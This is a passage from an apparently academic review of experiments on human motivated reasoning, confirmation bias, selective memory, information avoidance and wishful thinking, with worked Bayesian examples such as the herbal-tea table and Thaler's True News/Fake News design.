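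The 1.7 is more trustworthy than the 8.4, which depends on how the students were sorted. When Qiao used a different sorting method, which put 63 students in the best-fit group, that group's increase fell to 4.9 points. Sorting students by the same answers that serve as the baseline could also exaggerate the increase. In seven of the nine problems, picking the best fit led to a lower probability of X, so a student whose equal-pay answers were low partly by chance would look more like a best-fit reasoner. That student would then tend to give higher answers in the other block even without a wish. Each student gave 27 answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

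Qiao did not observe students changing their explanation either. In the problem described above, six of the seven students whose equal-pay answers were closest to the best-fit ones made a large jump towards the answers implied by the other cart, which looks like a switch. But if switching caused the effect, the effect should have been larger in problems where a weaker wish was enough to cause a switch. The estimates were in that direction but were not statistically significant. Asking people in a follow-up study which explanation they are using would be more informative than running a larger version of the same experiment.

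### Counting good news twice

Hearing the same thing from two friends is stronger evidence if each found it out separately than if both read it in the same newspaper. People tend to overlook this, an error economists call *correlation neglect*. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, asked whether people make this error more when the news is good.

The participants took a short intelligence test and then received two reports on whether they had scored in the top half. Each report was right two-thirds of the time. The first came from a computer player called Ann. A second player, Bob, either repeated Ann's report or gave a new one, with equal probability. Two independent reports of a top-half score should multiply the odds of such a score by four, but a report and its copy should only double them. The participants didn't know which they had, so they should have multiplied the odds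 by 2.5.

When the reports agree, Bob's is more likely to be a copy, and the chance that it was new falls from 50% to between 25% and 40%, depending on how well the person thought they had done. Participants generally overestimated this chance. Those with two good reports gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher than those with two bad ones, after adjusting for what each should have believed. The difference disappeared in a control group of similar size, where the reports were about a randomly drawn ball instead of anyone's intelligence.

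This small bias did not show up in what participants believed about themselves. They gave good news 64% of its proper weight and bad news 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bolte and Fan calculate that even a 5-point error about the copying would have changed the weight of good news by at most about 3 points, too little for their experiment to detect. The bias also did not appear when participants simply guessed whether Bob's report was new. Seeing two good reports instead of two bad ones had moved about 10% of participants from an answer below 50% to one of exactly 50%, and many people who answered 50% still guessed that the report was a copy.

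Bolte and Fan suggest that the bias could matter more where many sources repeat one another, as in the news. That is plausible, but their experiment had only two sources. The experiment is good evidence that a wish can affect one step of the reasoning, but it gives no evidence that the wish changed the conclusion.

### Convenient mistakes in easy sums

People can also make self-serving mistakes on problems that leave almost no room for interpretation. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) ran three sets of experiments in which a mistake could justify a selfish choice. In the simplest, people chose between money for themselves and a list of small payments to a charity. Adding a payment of zero to the list didn't change the total, but it made people about 6 percentage points less likely to choose the charity. The extra zero made almost no difference when both options gave money to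 charity, so people could evidently add zero correctly when they had nothing to gain from a mistake.

Motives also sometimes improved people's reasoning, as in the card puzzle. Across the 5,432 participants in *Motivated Errors*, selfish motives sometimes worsened and sometimes reduced both correlation neglect and *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen.

Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reran the original code on the original data and got exactly the same results. They couldn't thoroughly check whether other reasonable analyses would agree, because essential data on individual participants were missing. The successful rerun makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the results would hold with new participants.

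These experiments measured choices, so it is uncertain what the participants believed. Someone who keeps the money may know that a zero changes nothing and use it as an excuse. Exley and Kessler describe their results as consistent with people *acting* confused, which leaves this possibility open. If so, their results are better evidence about how people excuse selfishness than about how wishes change beliefs.

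### Forgetting bad news

Even people who weigh bad news properly when they hear it may not keep it in mind. For *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on their performance on an intelligence test, then compared their beliefs about it soon afterwards and a month later. Good feedback had a lasting effect, while bad feedback lowered people's opinion of their performance only temporarily. People were also worse at recalling bad feedback than good feedback.

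Forgetting of this kind could produce the error in the table of test results. Someone who gets a bad result and then a clear one may correctly put their chance of illness at 50% that evening. If they later forget the bad result but remember the clear one, they will come to believe the chance is 20%, without ever having misjudged a piece of evidence.

When Zimmermann paid people for holding accurate beliefs, the bias shrank. This suggests that people could still recall the bad feedback when they had a reason to. The result also fits Kunda's view that people who want to be accurate search their memories more thoroughly.

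Unlike most experiments on scrutiny, Zimmermann's followed the same kind of belief over time, so it could show when the bias appeared. Other economists, including Huffman, Raymond and Shvets in 2022, have since reported self-serving memory as well. The evidence for forgetting is therefore fairly good, though it comes from far fewer studies than the evidence for uneven scrutiny, and much of it concerns people's own abilities. Results conflict on whether people also give bad news too little weight when they first hear it.

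### Declining to find out

People can avoid having to discount or forget bad news by not finding it out. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied this behavior in people at risk of Huntington's disease in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). Huntington's is a fatal inherited brain illness that usually appears in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they have. The test costs little, yet few people at risk took it before they had symptoms.

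People who hadn't taken the test were optimistic about their health. They also made major decisions, such as when to retire, much as if they didn't have the disease, while people who knew they had it chose quite differently. Someone with a 50% risk should presumably plan for something in between, so these choices suggest that untested people treated the missing result as a good one.

People became more likely to take the test as their risk rose, whereas fear alone would probably have made them less likely to take it. One possible explanation is that early symptoms make the hopeful belief harder to justify, so avoiding the test no longer protects it.

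The study was not an experiment, and people who decline a test may differ in other ways from those who take it, but the decision has far higher stakes than 13 cents or a score on a puzzle. It is well established that some people avoid information they fear. It is harder to show that avoiding it distorts their beliefs, since someone who turns down the test and plans for even odds has made no error of reasoning. Many people also have good reasons not to want a result. In 2013 no treatment could slow Huntington's disease, so the test offered little medical benefit and could take away years of relative peace of mind.

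## Confirmation bias, and how it differs from wanting something to be true

Confirmation bias can arise even when people don't care what the answer is. In a 1998 review, Nickerson described it as usually unwitting. Some experiments concern which evidence people look for, and others concern how they interpret it once they have it.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

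One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted Wason's rule, so she announced that each number was two more than the last. When Wason said this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She reached the right rule on her fifth announcement.

Only six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement. The six had tried eight sets of numbers on average, while those whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four. The six also tried sets that conflicted with their written ideas much more often than the others did. For example, someone who suspects that the numbers go up by two can try 2-4-7, and if that set fits the rule, the guess is wrong.

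The students may have wanted their own guesses to be right, but there is a simpler explanation for what they did.

### When looking for a "yes" makes sense

Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that people generally test an idea by checking cases where they expect a "yes", which they call a *positive test strategy*. This strategy failed in Wason's task because every set that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so the answer was always "yes". If the rule had been "three even numbers", trying 1-3-5 would have exposed the mistake. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", only sets that go up by two could have exposed it.

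Outside the laboratory, positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor thinks they are the people with a certain gene. In fact, 100 people have the gene, and 60 of them are ill. If the doctor examines someone with the gene, there is a 40% chance that the person is healthy, which would show that she is wrong. If she examines someone without the gene, the chance that the person is ill, which would also show that she is wrong, is only 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%. Examining someone with the gene is therefore 99 times as likely to reveal her mistake.

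When an idea picks out about as many cases as really have the property, the general rule is:

**chance that an expected "yes" is wrong ÷ chance that an expected "no" is wrong = (1 − p) ÷ p**

Here *p* is the share of all cases that have the property. Positive tests are more likely to expose a mistake whenever *p* is below one half, and most things people investigate are rarer than that. Even in Wason's task, only about one in six random sets is in increasing order. Positive tests failed there because the guess "up by two" was much too narrow, covering only a tiny fraction of the increasing sets.

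The choice of test also depends on which mistakes matter. An employer who checks only on the people she hired will learn whether any of them are incompetent, but not whether she turned away someone good. That may be enough for her. For a dangerous infection, it is more important to check people who seem not to have it.

A variant of Wason's task suggests that the students weren't protecting their guesses. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues kept the same rule, but instead of telling people whether a set fitted, they called increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED". People did much better, although they tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail. They now had two ideas to test, and a set they expected to be MED could turn out to be DAX. The new labels seem unlikely to have made them less attached to their guesses.

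Positive testing still misleads people who read too much into the answers. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both "up by two" and "increasing", so learning that it fits the rule gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between them and should leave their relative odds unchanged. A student who grows more confident of "up by two" over "increasing" after several such answers has misread the evidence, even if the tests were well chosen.

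### How misreading can make a false belief permanent

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, modelled what happens when people misread evidence that contradicts their current belief. A person starts by thinking that two claims are equally likely. Signals then arrive one at a time, each with the same chance of pointing to the true claim. Once the person leans towards one claim, they mistake some of the contrary signals for support. They don't notice these mistakes, and otherwise they follow Bayes' rule.

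Suppose the signals are 70% accurate, B is true, and the person leans towards A because the first signal was misleading. They misread 30% of the signals that favour B as favouring A. Of the next 100 signals, about 30 point to A and 70 to B, but if the person keeps leaning towards A, they misread 21 of the 70, so 51 seem to favour A and 49 seem to favour B. More evidence therefore tends to make them surer of the false claim. Once A seems to be five signals ahead, they will put the odds at 69 to 1 in its favour.

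If the person read every signal correctly, they would eventually become sure of the truth. They can become permanently sure of the false claim only if the share of contrary signals they misread is above 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the accuracy of the signals. For 70% accuracy, the threshold is 28.6%. The model's formulas give these results:

| Contrary signals misread | Signals that seem to favour A when B is true and the person leans to A | Chance of ending up sure of the false claim | The same chance if the first signal was misleading |
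|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 51% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 65% | 19% | 57% |

The risk is small just above the threshold but rises quickly. If people misread half of the contrary signals, most of those whose first signal is misleading never correct their belief.

The model also implies that people are overconfident on average, but that those who have recently changed their minds may be too cautious. While they held the old view, they probably mistook some evidence against it for support, so more evidence supports the new view than they realise.

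These results depend on people failing to notice that something is wrong. Someone who knows that the signals are 70% accurate should be suspicious when they split 51 to 49, because such an even split is unlikely whichever claim is true. Liu (2024) also objects, in *Essays on Information and Non-Bayesian Beliefs*, that people in experiments generally move in the direction the evidence points, even if by the wrong amount, and seldom take contrary evidence as support. Rabin and Schrag expected much the same results if people merely overlooked contrary signals, but the bias would have to be stronger. At 70% accuracy, people would have to overlook more than 57% of the contrary signals.

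John Darley and Paget Gross found something similar to the model's prediction in a 1983 experiment where the participants had no obvious reason to want a particular answer. They asked 70 students to estimate the reading level of a nine-year-old girl. Some students learned that her parents were college graduates and watched her playing in a well-off neighbourhood. Others learned that her parents had blue-collar jobs and watched her playing in a poor one. Half of each group then gave an estimate, and the average grade level was 4.29 in the first group and 3.90 in the second. The rest first watched the same video of the girl answering questions with mixed success, and their averages were 4.67 and 3.71.

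The video should have given both groups a better idea of how well the girl could read, yet the gap between their average estimates grew from 0.39 to 0.96 of a grade. Each average came from only about 17 students, so the size of the change is uncertain. But the experimenters had decided what each student would expect, so the result can't come from students who already had different outlooks interpreting the video differently.

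People can reasonably let their expectations affect how they read ambiguous evidence. A teacher who knows that a student understands the subject may rightly read an unclear exam answer in the student's favour. But she would be wrong to treat the resulting good mark as new evidence of the student's ability, because she would be counting her original opinion twice.

### The capital punishment experiment

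The most famous experiment on confirmation bias was about capital punishment, a subject on which people usually have wishes as well as beliefs. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper selected 48 Stanford students from a survey of 151. Half supported capital punishment and believed that it deterred murder, and the other half opposed it and doubted that it did.

Each student read about two invented studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result. For each study, the students saw the result first, then the method, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. They rated the studies on a scale from −8 to 8.

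| Average rating of how well the study was done | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Opponents thought poorly of both studies, but each side preferred the one that agreed with it. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*. Lord and his colleagues also made the bolder claim that reading mixed evidence had driven the groups further apart. At the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

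These figures are weak evidence that anyone's attitude changed, because they come from the students' own reports. To answer accurately, students had to remember how strongly they had felt before. Someone who had just written an essay criticising the opposing study might also say "more in favour" to express a firm opinion. Asking the same question before and after the reading avoids this problem.

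Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation in people's reports of how their own attitudes had changed. But according to the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence does make some people's attitudes more extreme, but infrequently.

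The original design also lacked a control group, because every student read both studies. Even a before-and-after comparison could not show whether their views would have changed anyway. To find out whether an opposing study hardens people's views, researchers need to choose at random who reads it.

### What became of the backfire effect

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three experiments of this kind, on gun control (about 2,100 people), the minimum wage (about 1,200) and capital punishment (about 700). They randomly varied how much evidence people received for and against each policy, and found no sign that the evidence moved people's views away from the side it supported.

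In the capital punishment experiment, each study that found a deterrent effect moved liberals 0.30 points on a seven-point scale towards believing in one. Each study that found none moved conservatives 0.50 points the other way. Opinions about the policy itself moved less, and the studies that found deterrence left liberals' support for capital punishment almost unchanged. In the minimum wage experiment, videos against an increase lowered the minimum wage people wanted by $1.38 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. Videos for an increase raised it by $1.51 and $0.80, respectively. All these figures are adjusted for people's initial views and other characteristics.

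The effects on views about gun control were mostly too small to distinguish from zero. One result looked like backlash, but only among people who considered gun control unimportant, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight errors in the published article, none of which changes a conclusion.

As part of the capital punishment experiment, 118 people took part in an exact replication of the 1979 study, reading one study on each side. Supporters rated the quality of the study they agreed with 3.2 points higher than that of the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. The groups also reported moving further apart, by even more than the Stanford students had reported. The original results replicated well, but the claim that evidence had polarised the groups did not hold up. When Guess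 and Coppock compared people who had been given different evidence at random, opinions moved in the direction of the evidence.

Someone can think a study is poor and still be slightly persuaded by it. If it persuades people on both sides by a similar amount, they will move in the same direction and stay about as far apart as before, much as Daphne and the more sceptical reader did in Kahan's climate example.

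The idea that contrary evidence strengthens a belief became widely known as the *backfire effect* after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published a set of experiments in 2010. In one, conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction saying it did not. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none reliably backfired. Some people may still react this way to some corrections, but it is not the usual response.

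People may still weigh evidence unevenly even though studies have failed to find a backfire effect. They may change their beliefs in the direction the evidence supports, but by less than they should, and biased assimilation remains one of the better-supported findings in this area.

### Setting wishes against expectations

The capital punishment experiments can't separate wishes from expectations. To do that, researchers need people who believe one thing and hope for another.

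In a 2011 study by Anthony Bastardi, Eric Uhlmann and Lee Ross, the participants expected to become parents and believed that care at home was better for children than day care. Some planned to use day care anyway, so they had a reason to hope they were wrong. Everyone read two invented studies with opposite results. Those who planned to use day care rated the study that supported it more highly, and afterwards they were much less convinced that home care was superior. If prior belief had determined the ratings, everyone should have preferred the study that favoured home care.

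We would expect this if wishes can outweigh beliefs. However, the researchers could not assign childcare plans at random, so the people who planned to use day care may have been less sure of their original belief, or may have known more children who had done well there.

In a larger test published in 2017, Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay asked 900 Americans whom they wanted to win the 2016 presidential election and whom they expected to win, then showed them polling evidence that favoured one candidate. For someone who wanted Trump to win but expected Clinton to, a poll that favoured Trump was welcome but contradicted their belief. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence was welcome, whether or not it agreed with what they had expected. The researchers found little sign of a separate confirmation bias.

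Changes in belief are hard to compare between people who start with different beliefs. Evidence that should double the odds of a claim moves someone who is 50% confident in it to 67%, but someone who is 80% confident only to 89%. People who receive evidence for what they already expect should therefore often move by fewer percentage points, which could hide a confirmation bias in any study that measures change this way.

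Liu avoided this problem by analysing odds, and got different results. In the study, 183 University of Maryland students judged four political questions, such as whether American unemployment in 2017 was at least 5%, and four neutral ones, such as the capacity of an arena in Sydney. For each question, they received six signals, each 70% accurate, and gave a new probability after every signal. Liu assumed that students wanted the figures to look good under presidents from their own party and bad under presidents from the other party.

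Wanting an answer to be true multiplied its odds by only about 1.05 at each step, enough to move someone from 50% to 51%, and even this could have been due to chance. Liu reports a much stronger bias towards whatever students already believed. But in the same analysis, students gave their existing odds only 54% of the proper weight, which nearly cancels out that bias. A student who started at 70% would treat that belief as if it were 71%, and one who started at 90% would treat it as 89%. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of confirmation bias than the headline result suggests.

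A cleaner test would assign both the wish and the expectation at random. Darley and Gross did this for expectations by choosing what students learned about the girl's background, and Qiao did it for wishes by paying students more if the computer had picked a particular urn. Combining the methods would show how much wishes and expectations each contribute, without having to infer what people want from their party or childcare plans.

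## How to tell a wish from a reasonable prior belief

In the capital punishment experiment, supporters and opponents each judged the study that supported their view to be better. Their wishes could explain this, but so could their prior beliefs. Even people who don't care about the answer will rate the same study differently if they start with different beliefs, and they can do so without breaking Bayes' rule. Anyone who wants to show that a wish affected a judgement has to rule out the effect of prior beliefs first.

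### Why uneven ratings don't prove a motive

The argument has four steps:

1. People have had different experiences and learned from different sources, so they can reasonably start with different beliefs.
2. Readers seldom know how reliable a study or a newspaper is. They have to estimate it, partly from whether its reports fit what they already have reason to believe.
3. Readers with different beliefs will therefore trust the same report to different degrees, whatever they hope is true.
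4. People usually want their beliefs to be true, so the reports they find implausible are mostly also the ones they dislike.

If this is right, wishful readers and fair-minded ones will often give similar ratings. Druckman and McGrath (2018) call this the "observational equivalence problem" in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*.

It may seem unfair to judge a study by its result, but Bayes' rule can require it. Suppose Maria has no stake in whether herbal teas shorten colds. She thinks that 10% of them do, and that 80% of studies on the subject are sound. Sound studies always get the right answer, while flawed ones report that the tea works half the time, whether it does or not. Out of 1,000 studies, each of a different tea, she should expect these results:

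| Result of the study | Sound studies | Flawed studies | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea works | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| The tea doesn't work | 720 | 100 | 88% |

When Maria reads that a tea works, her trust in that study should fall from 80% to 44%. If the study had found that the tea didn't work, her trust should have risen to 88%. Her neighbour Tom, who thinks that 90% of herbal teas work, should react the opposite way, so his trust in the favourable study should be 88%. They disagree widely about the quality of the same study, though neither has misjudged it or wished for anything.

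The surprising study should still change Maria's mind. Of the 180 studies that report success, 90 are about teas that really work, so her probability should go from 10% to 50%. Tom's should go from 90% to 99%. Both changes multiply the odds by nine, so Maria and Tom treat the study as equally strong evidence about the tea, even though they disagree about whether the study is sound.

Maria would be wrong to then treat the study as having only a 44% chance of being sound and work out her new belief about the tea from that figure. She would be using her doubts about herbal tea twice, which is confirmation bias, and would end up at 22% instead of 50%.

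Researchers have made versions of this argument for decades. Koehler showed in 1993 that people can follow Bayes' rule while letting their prior beliefs affect how they judge evidence. In 1999 Alan Gerber and Donald Green published a simple Bayesian model in which people find evidence more convincing when it agrees with what they already believe.

Randomly assigning people to groups doesn't by itself separate the effect of a wish from that of a reasonable prior belief. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods as leading to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, but changing the conclusion also changes how plausible it is. In the other, they attribute identical information to a friendly or an unfriendly party, which also changes how much reason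 people have to trust the source.

Druckman and McGrath find the same ambiguity throughout the research on climate change. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans that humans are warming the climate, but not more knowledgeable Republicans. They may have rejected the message because they disliked it, or because they sincerely distrusted climate scientists, in which case a message from someone they trusted might have persuaded them.

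Even a belief that moves away from the evidence may not be motivated. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people can sometimes reasonably become more confident in opposite conclusions after seeing the same data. For example, if a voter overhears a well-informed politician recommending a bill to his supporters, whose interests conflict with hers, she has good reason to like the bill less.

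None of this shows that people are unbiased, because researchers who can choose priors freely can find a Bayesian model to fit almost any pattern of ratings. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) therefore calls much of this evidence "symmetrically undiagnostic", meaning that it neither supports nor undermines the idea that people roughly follow Bayes' rule.

A wish may also have produced the prior. Someone who is confident because of real evidence and someone who is confident because of a wish will respond to new information in similar ways, a problem that Little (2025) analyses formally in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*. A wish can also shape whom people trust. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, also by Little, proposes that people distort beliefs they don't care about to protect ones they do. Someone who hates environmental regulation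 might therefore come to distrust climate scientists, and then discount their studies exactly as a Bayesian would.

### A message that should change nobody's trust

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to give people a message that is welcome or unwelcome but never surprising. In the experiment described in *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024), Americans answered questions with numerical answers. One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate for 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave their median guess, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

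Suppose a Republican guesses 60. She then sees a message that the answer is greater than 60, which she would welcome if she wants to believe that crime rose under Obama. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Nobody tells her which, and she has to give the probability that it was True News.

True News would send this message if the answer is above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 60. She gives each a chance of one half, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change her trust in the source. The same is true of a message that the answer is below 60. Maria had to distrust the favourable study because she thought its result unlikely, but people who give their median guess should find both messages equally likely, whatever they believe about crime.

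Thaler represents the effect of a wish by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

**log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (m₁ − m₂)**

The odds refer to the message having come from True News. Given what the message says, m₁ measures how much the person would like the source to be True News, and m₂ measures how much they would like it to be Fake News. φ (phi) measures how susceptible the person is to these wishes. Without the last term, the equation is Bayes' rule in odds form, with the terms added rather than multiplied because they are logarithms. The last term adds the wish as if it were another piece of evidence.

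In this experiment the log likelihood ratio is zero, so if φ is also zero, people should trust both messages equally. This holds even if they give their prior odds too much weight or new evidence too little, because those mistakes affect both messages in the same way. Thaler can therefore separate wishes from confirmation bias. He can't separate φ from the strength of the wish, however, because a strong wish in someone who resists it would look the same as a weak wish in someone who gives in to it.

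Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 and analysed the answers of 987 people, of whom 897 preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the topics. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap was wider among people with a stronger preference for one party.

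On the political topics, people trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones, but they didn't trust false messages more on neutral topics. This suggests that some of the beliefs people brought to the experiment were themselves products of motivated reasoning. If someone's guess is too high, the true message is that the answer is lower, and the false message is that it is higher still. People who had guessed too high because they wanted the answer to be high would find the false message more welcome.

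Accurate answers improved participants' chance of a $10 bonus, which gave them some reason to say what they believed, though they may still have been cheering for their party. Half of them could revise their guess after the message, and they followed friendly messages more often than unfriendly ones. If they had only wanted to express loyalty, they could have done so in their first guess.

A more serious worry is that the argument depends on people reporting their true median. If the Republican who said 60 really thought there was a 54.5% chance that the answer was higher, and thought the two sources equally likely, Bayes' rule alone would give a gap of 9 points. Random mistakes of this kind would cancel out across people. Mistakes could explain the result only if Republicans gave guesses slightly more favourable to Democrats than they really believed, and Democrats gave guesses slightly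 more favourable to Republicans.

That could happen if people answered quickly and their second thoughts were more partisan. Thaler replies that people spent about 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome messages. Similar times don't rule out this explanation, because people could drift towards their party's answer while thinking about either kind of message. But it is unclear why thinking longer would move them that way unless they wanted it to, so this explanation may amount to motivated reasoning at a different step.

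In 2019 Thaler repeated the experiment with 1,050 new participants, having preregistered the main analyses. The gap appeared again but was smaller, at 7.1 points on the questions he had kept word for word and 3.5 points on the other political questions. Three of the original topics (crime under Obama, gender and the media) showed no significant effect on their own. There is therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but 9 points is probably near the top of the plausible range for questions like these.

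### What many small pushes could add up to

If people would otherwise give a message a 50% chance of being true, a 9-point gap means they give a welcome message about 54.5% and an unwelcome one about 45.5%. The wish multiplies the odds by about 1.2 for a welcome message and divides them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one. By comparison, a signal that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds by 2.3.

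Ten such pushes in the same direction would multiply the odds by about 6, enough to move someone from 50% to 86%. None of the experiments described so far shows that the pushes accumulate this way. Thaler sent each person only one message per topic. Liu's students received six signals in a row, but their wishes had no clear effect that could accumulate.

Thaler asked people for a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. On political topics, strong partisans' ranges contained it 44% of the time, compared with 49% for moderates. This is an indirect hint that years of small biases from motivated reasoning made the partisans' beliefs less accurate, but years of slanted news could have had the same effect.

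If the pushes did accumulate, their effect would depend on how good the evidence was. Suppose a claim is true, and two people start at 50%, one of whom wishes it were false. Both see the same ten signals, each 70% accurate, and seven favour the claim. The person without the wish would end at 97%, and the wishful one at 83%. If the signals were only 60% accurate and six favoured the claim, the person without the wish would reach 69%, while the wishful one would fall to 27%. A small bias could therefore decide what people believe when the evidence is weak, but would mostly just slow their learning when it is strong. Thaler similarly expects that precise evidence would bring people with opposite wishes closer together.

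### What other designs can rule out

Researchers have tried several other ways around the problem. The cleaner ones tend to use information that nobody meets in ordinary life.

| Design | Explanation it rules out | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Signals of stated accuracy | People trust the source to different degrees | News rarely comes with a known accuracy |
| Messages about each person's median | Different trust in the source, and confirmation bias | Real sources aren't always right or always wrong |
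| Payoffs assigned at random | People started with different beliefs | Small sums and abstract tasks |
| Changes in the order of information | People had different beliefs or different information | Low, because people can read real arguments |

When people know that a signal is 70% accurate, they should all use the same likelihood ratio. But they generally react too little to such signals, which can hide a small effect of wishes. Telling people the accuracy also doesn't separate the effect of wishes from confirmation bias, since people may still overrate signals that fit what they already believe.

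Random payoffs, like the ones Qiao used, are the most direct solution, because the experimenter creates the wish. Thaler randomly assigned only the message and had to infer the wish from each person's party. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* reports that scholars now mostly agree that a test has to vary the wish itself, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly in politics. Random payoffs vary the wish cleanly, but wanting to win 13 cents may not affect people the same way as loyalty to a party they have supported for decades.

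Druckman and McGrath describe one of the few political experiments to vary people's goals. Toby Bolsen and colleagues gave participants information about a 2007 American energy law and told some of them that either Democrats or Republicans had endorsed it. People generally backed the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. But the endorsements had no such effect on people the researchers had asked to justify their view of the law.

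This counts against the idea that people followed their party only because they had good reason to trust it. Still, a party's endorsement is a sensible shortcut for someone who isn't reading closely, and the request may have made people read the facts instead. Druckman and McGrath add that the study used a single piece of information and unusually explicit instructions. Some participants had to justify their party affiliation, which may have encouraged them to side with their party.

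Researchers can also test for a wish by changing the order in which people learn things. Under Bayes' rule, the same information should lead to the same final belief in any order, but a wish can affect how people read an argument only if they have it first. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) used real ballot proposals and found that order mattered when people had to argue for a side, but not when they only learned which party supported the proposal. A difference between orders isn't conclusive evidence of motivated reasoning, because people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, whatever they want to be true.

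Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, presented the same fact to some people as real and to others as hypothetical. The first group gave their actual view on a related moral or political question, and the second said what their view would be if the fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, the fact changed views less when presented as real, particularly when it was unfavourable. The idea is that people have less reason to resist a hypothetical fact. But people can doubt a fact that a researcher reports as real, whereas the second group was asked to assume it was true, so ordinary distrust could produce some of the difference.

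All these designs compare groups, so they can't show why a particular person rejected a study. A common test is to ask whether that person would have trusted the study more if it had found the opposite. Maria would truthfully answer yes, even though she has no preference about the result. A more informative question is how someone with the same beliefs but nothing at stake would have judged the same result.

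## Wishful thinking about future outcomes and about oneself

Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishful thinking could produce this pattern, but people who mostly hear good things about one candidate may both like him and expect him to do well, and some people back whoever they think will win. Experiments can avoid this problem by giving people a reason to want a particular outcome, usually by paying them if it occurs.

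Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, combined the results of experiments on how wanting an outcome affects people's optimism about it. They also saw reason to expect less bias in forecasts than in other judgements, since events may soon prove a forecast wrong.

### Predicting a card and judging its chances

In the earliest of these experiments, which Marks published in 1951, children drew cards from packs with a known share of picture cards. They won a point for drawing a picture card from some packs and lost a point for drawing one from others. When only 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none expected to if they would lose a point.

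Adults show a weaker version of the same effect. Across 12 samples, the odds that people would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they didn't. This is about what we would see if 60% of people predicted a card that would win them something and 40% predicted the same card when it would make them lose something. But when experimenters asked how *likely* the outcome was, wanting it made almost no difference, with an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples.

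These two results are compatible. If half the cards in a pack are pictures, people know that the chance of drawing one is 50%, but they still have to predict one kind of card or the other, and predicting the kind they want is as likely to be right. The effect on predictions was largest for these evenly split packs, though the difference between packs could be due to chance. The effect persisted when one kind of card was more common, so using wishes to break ties is probably not the whole explanation.

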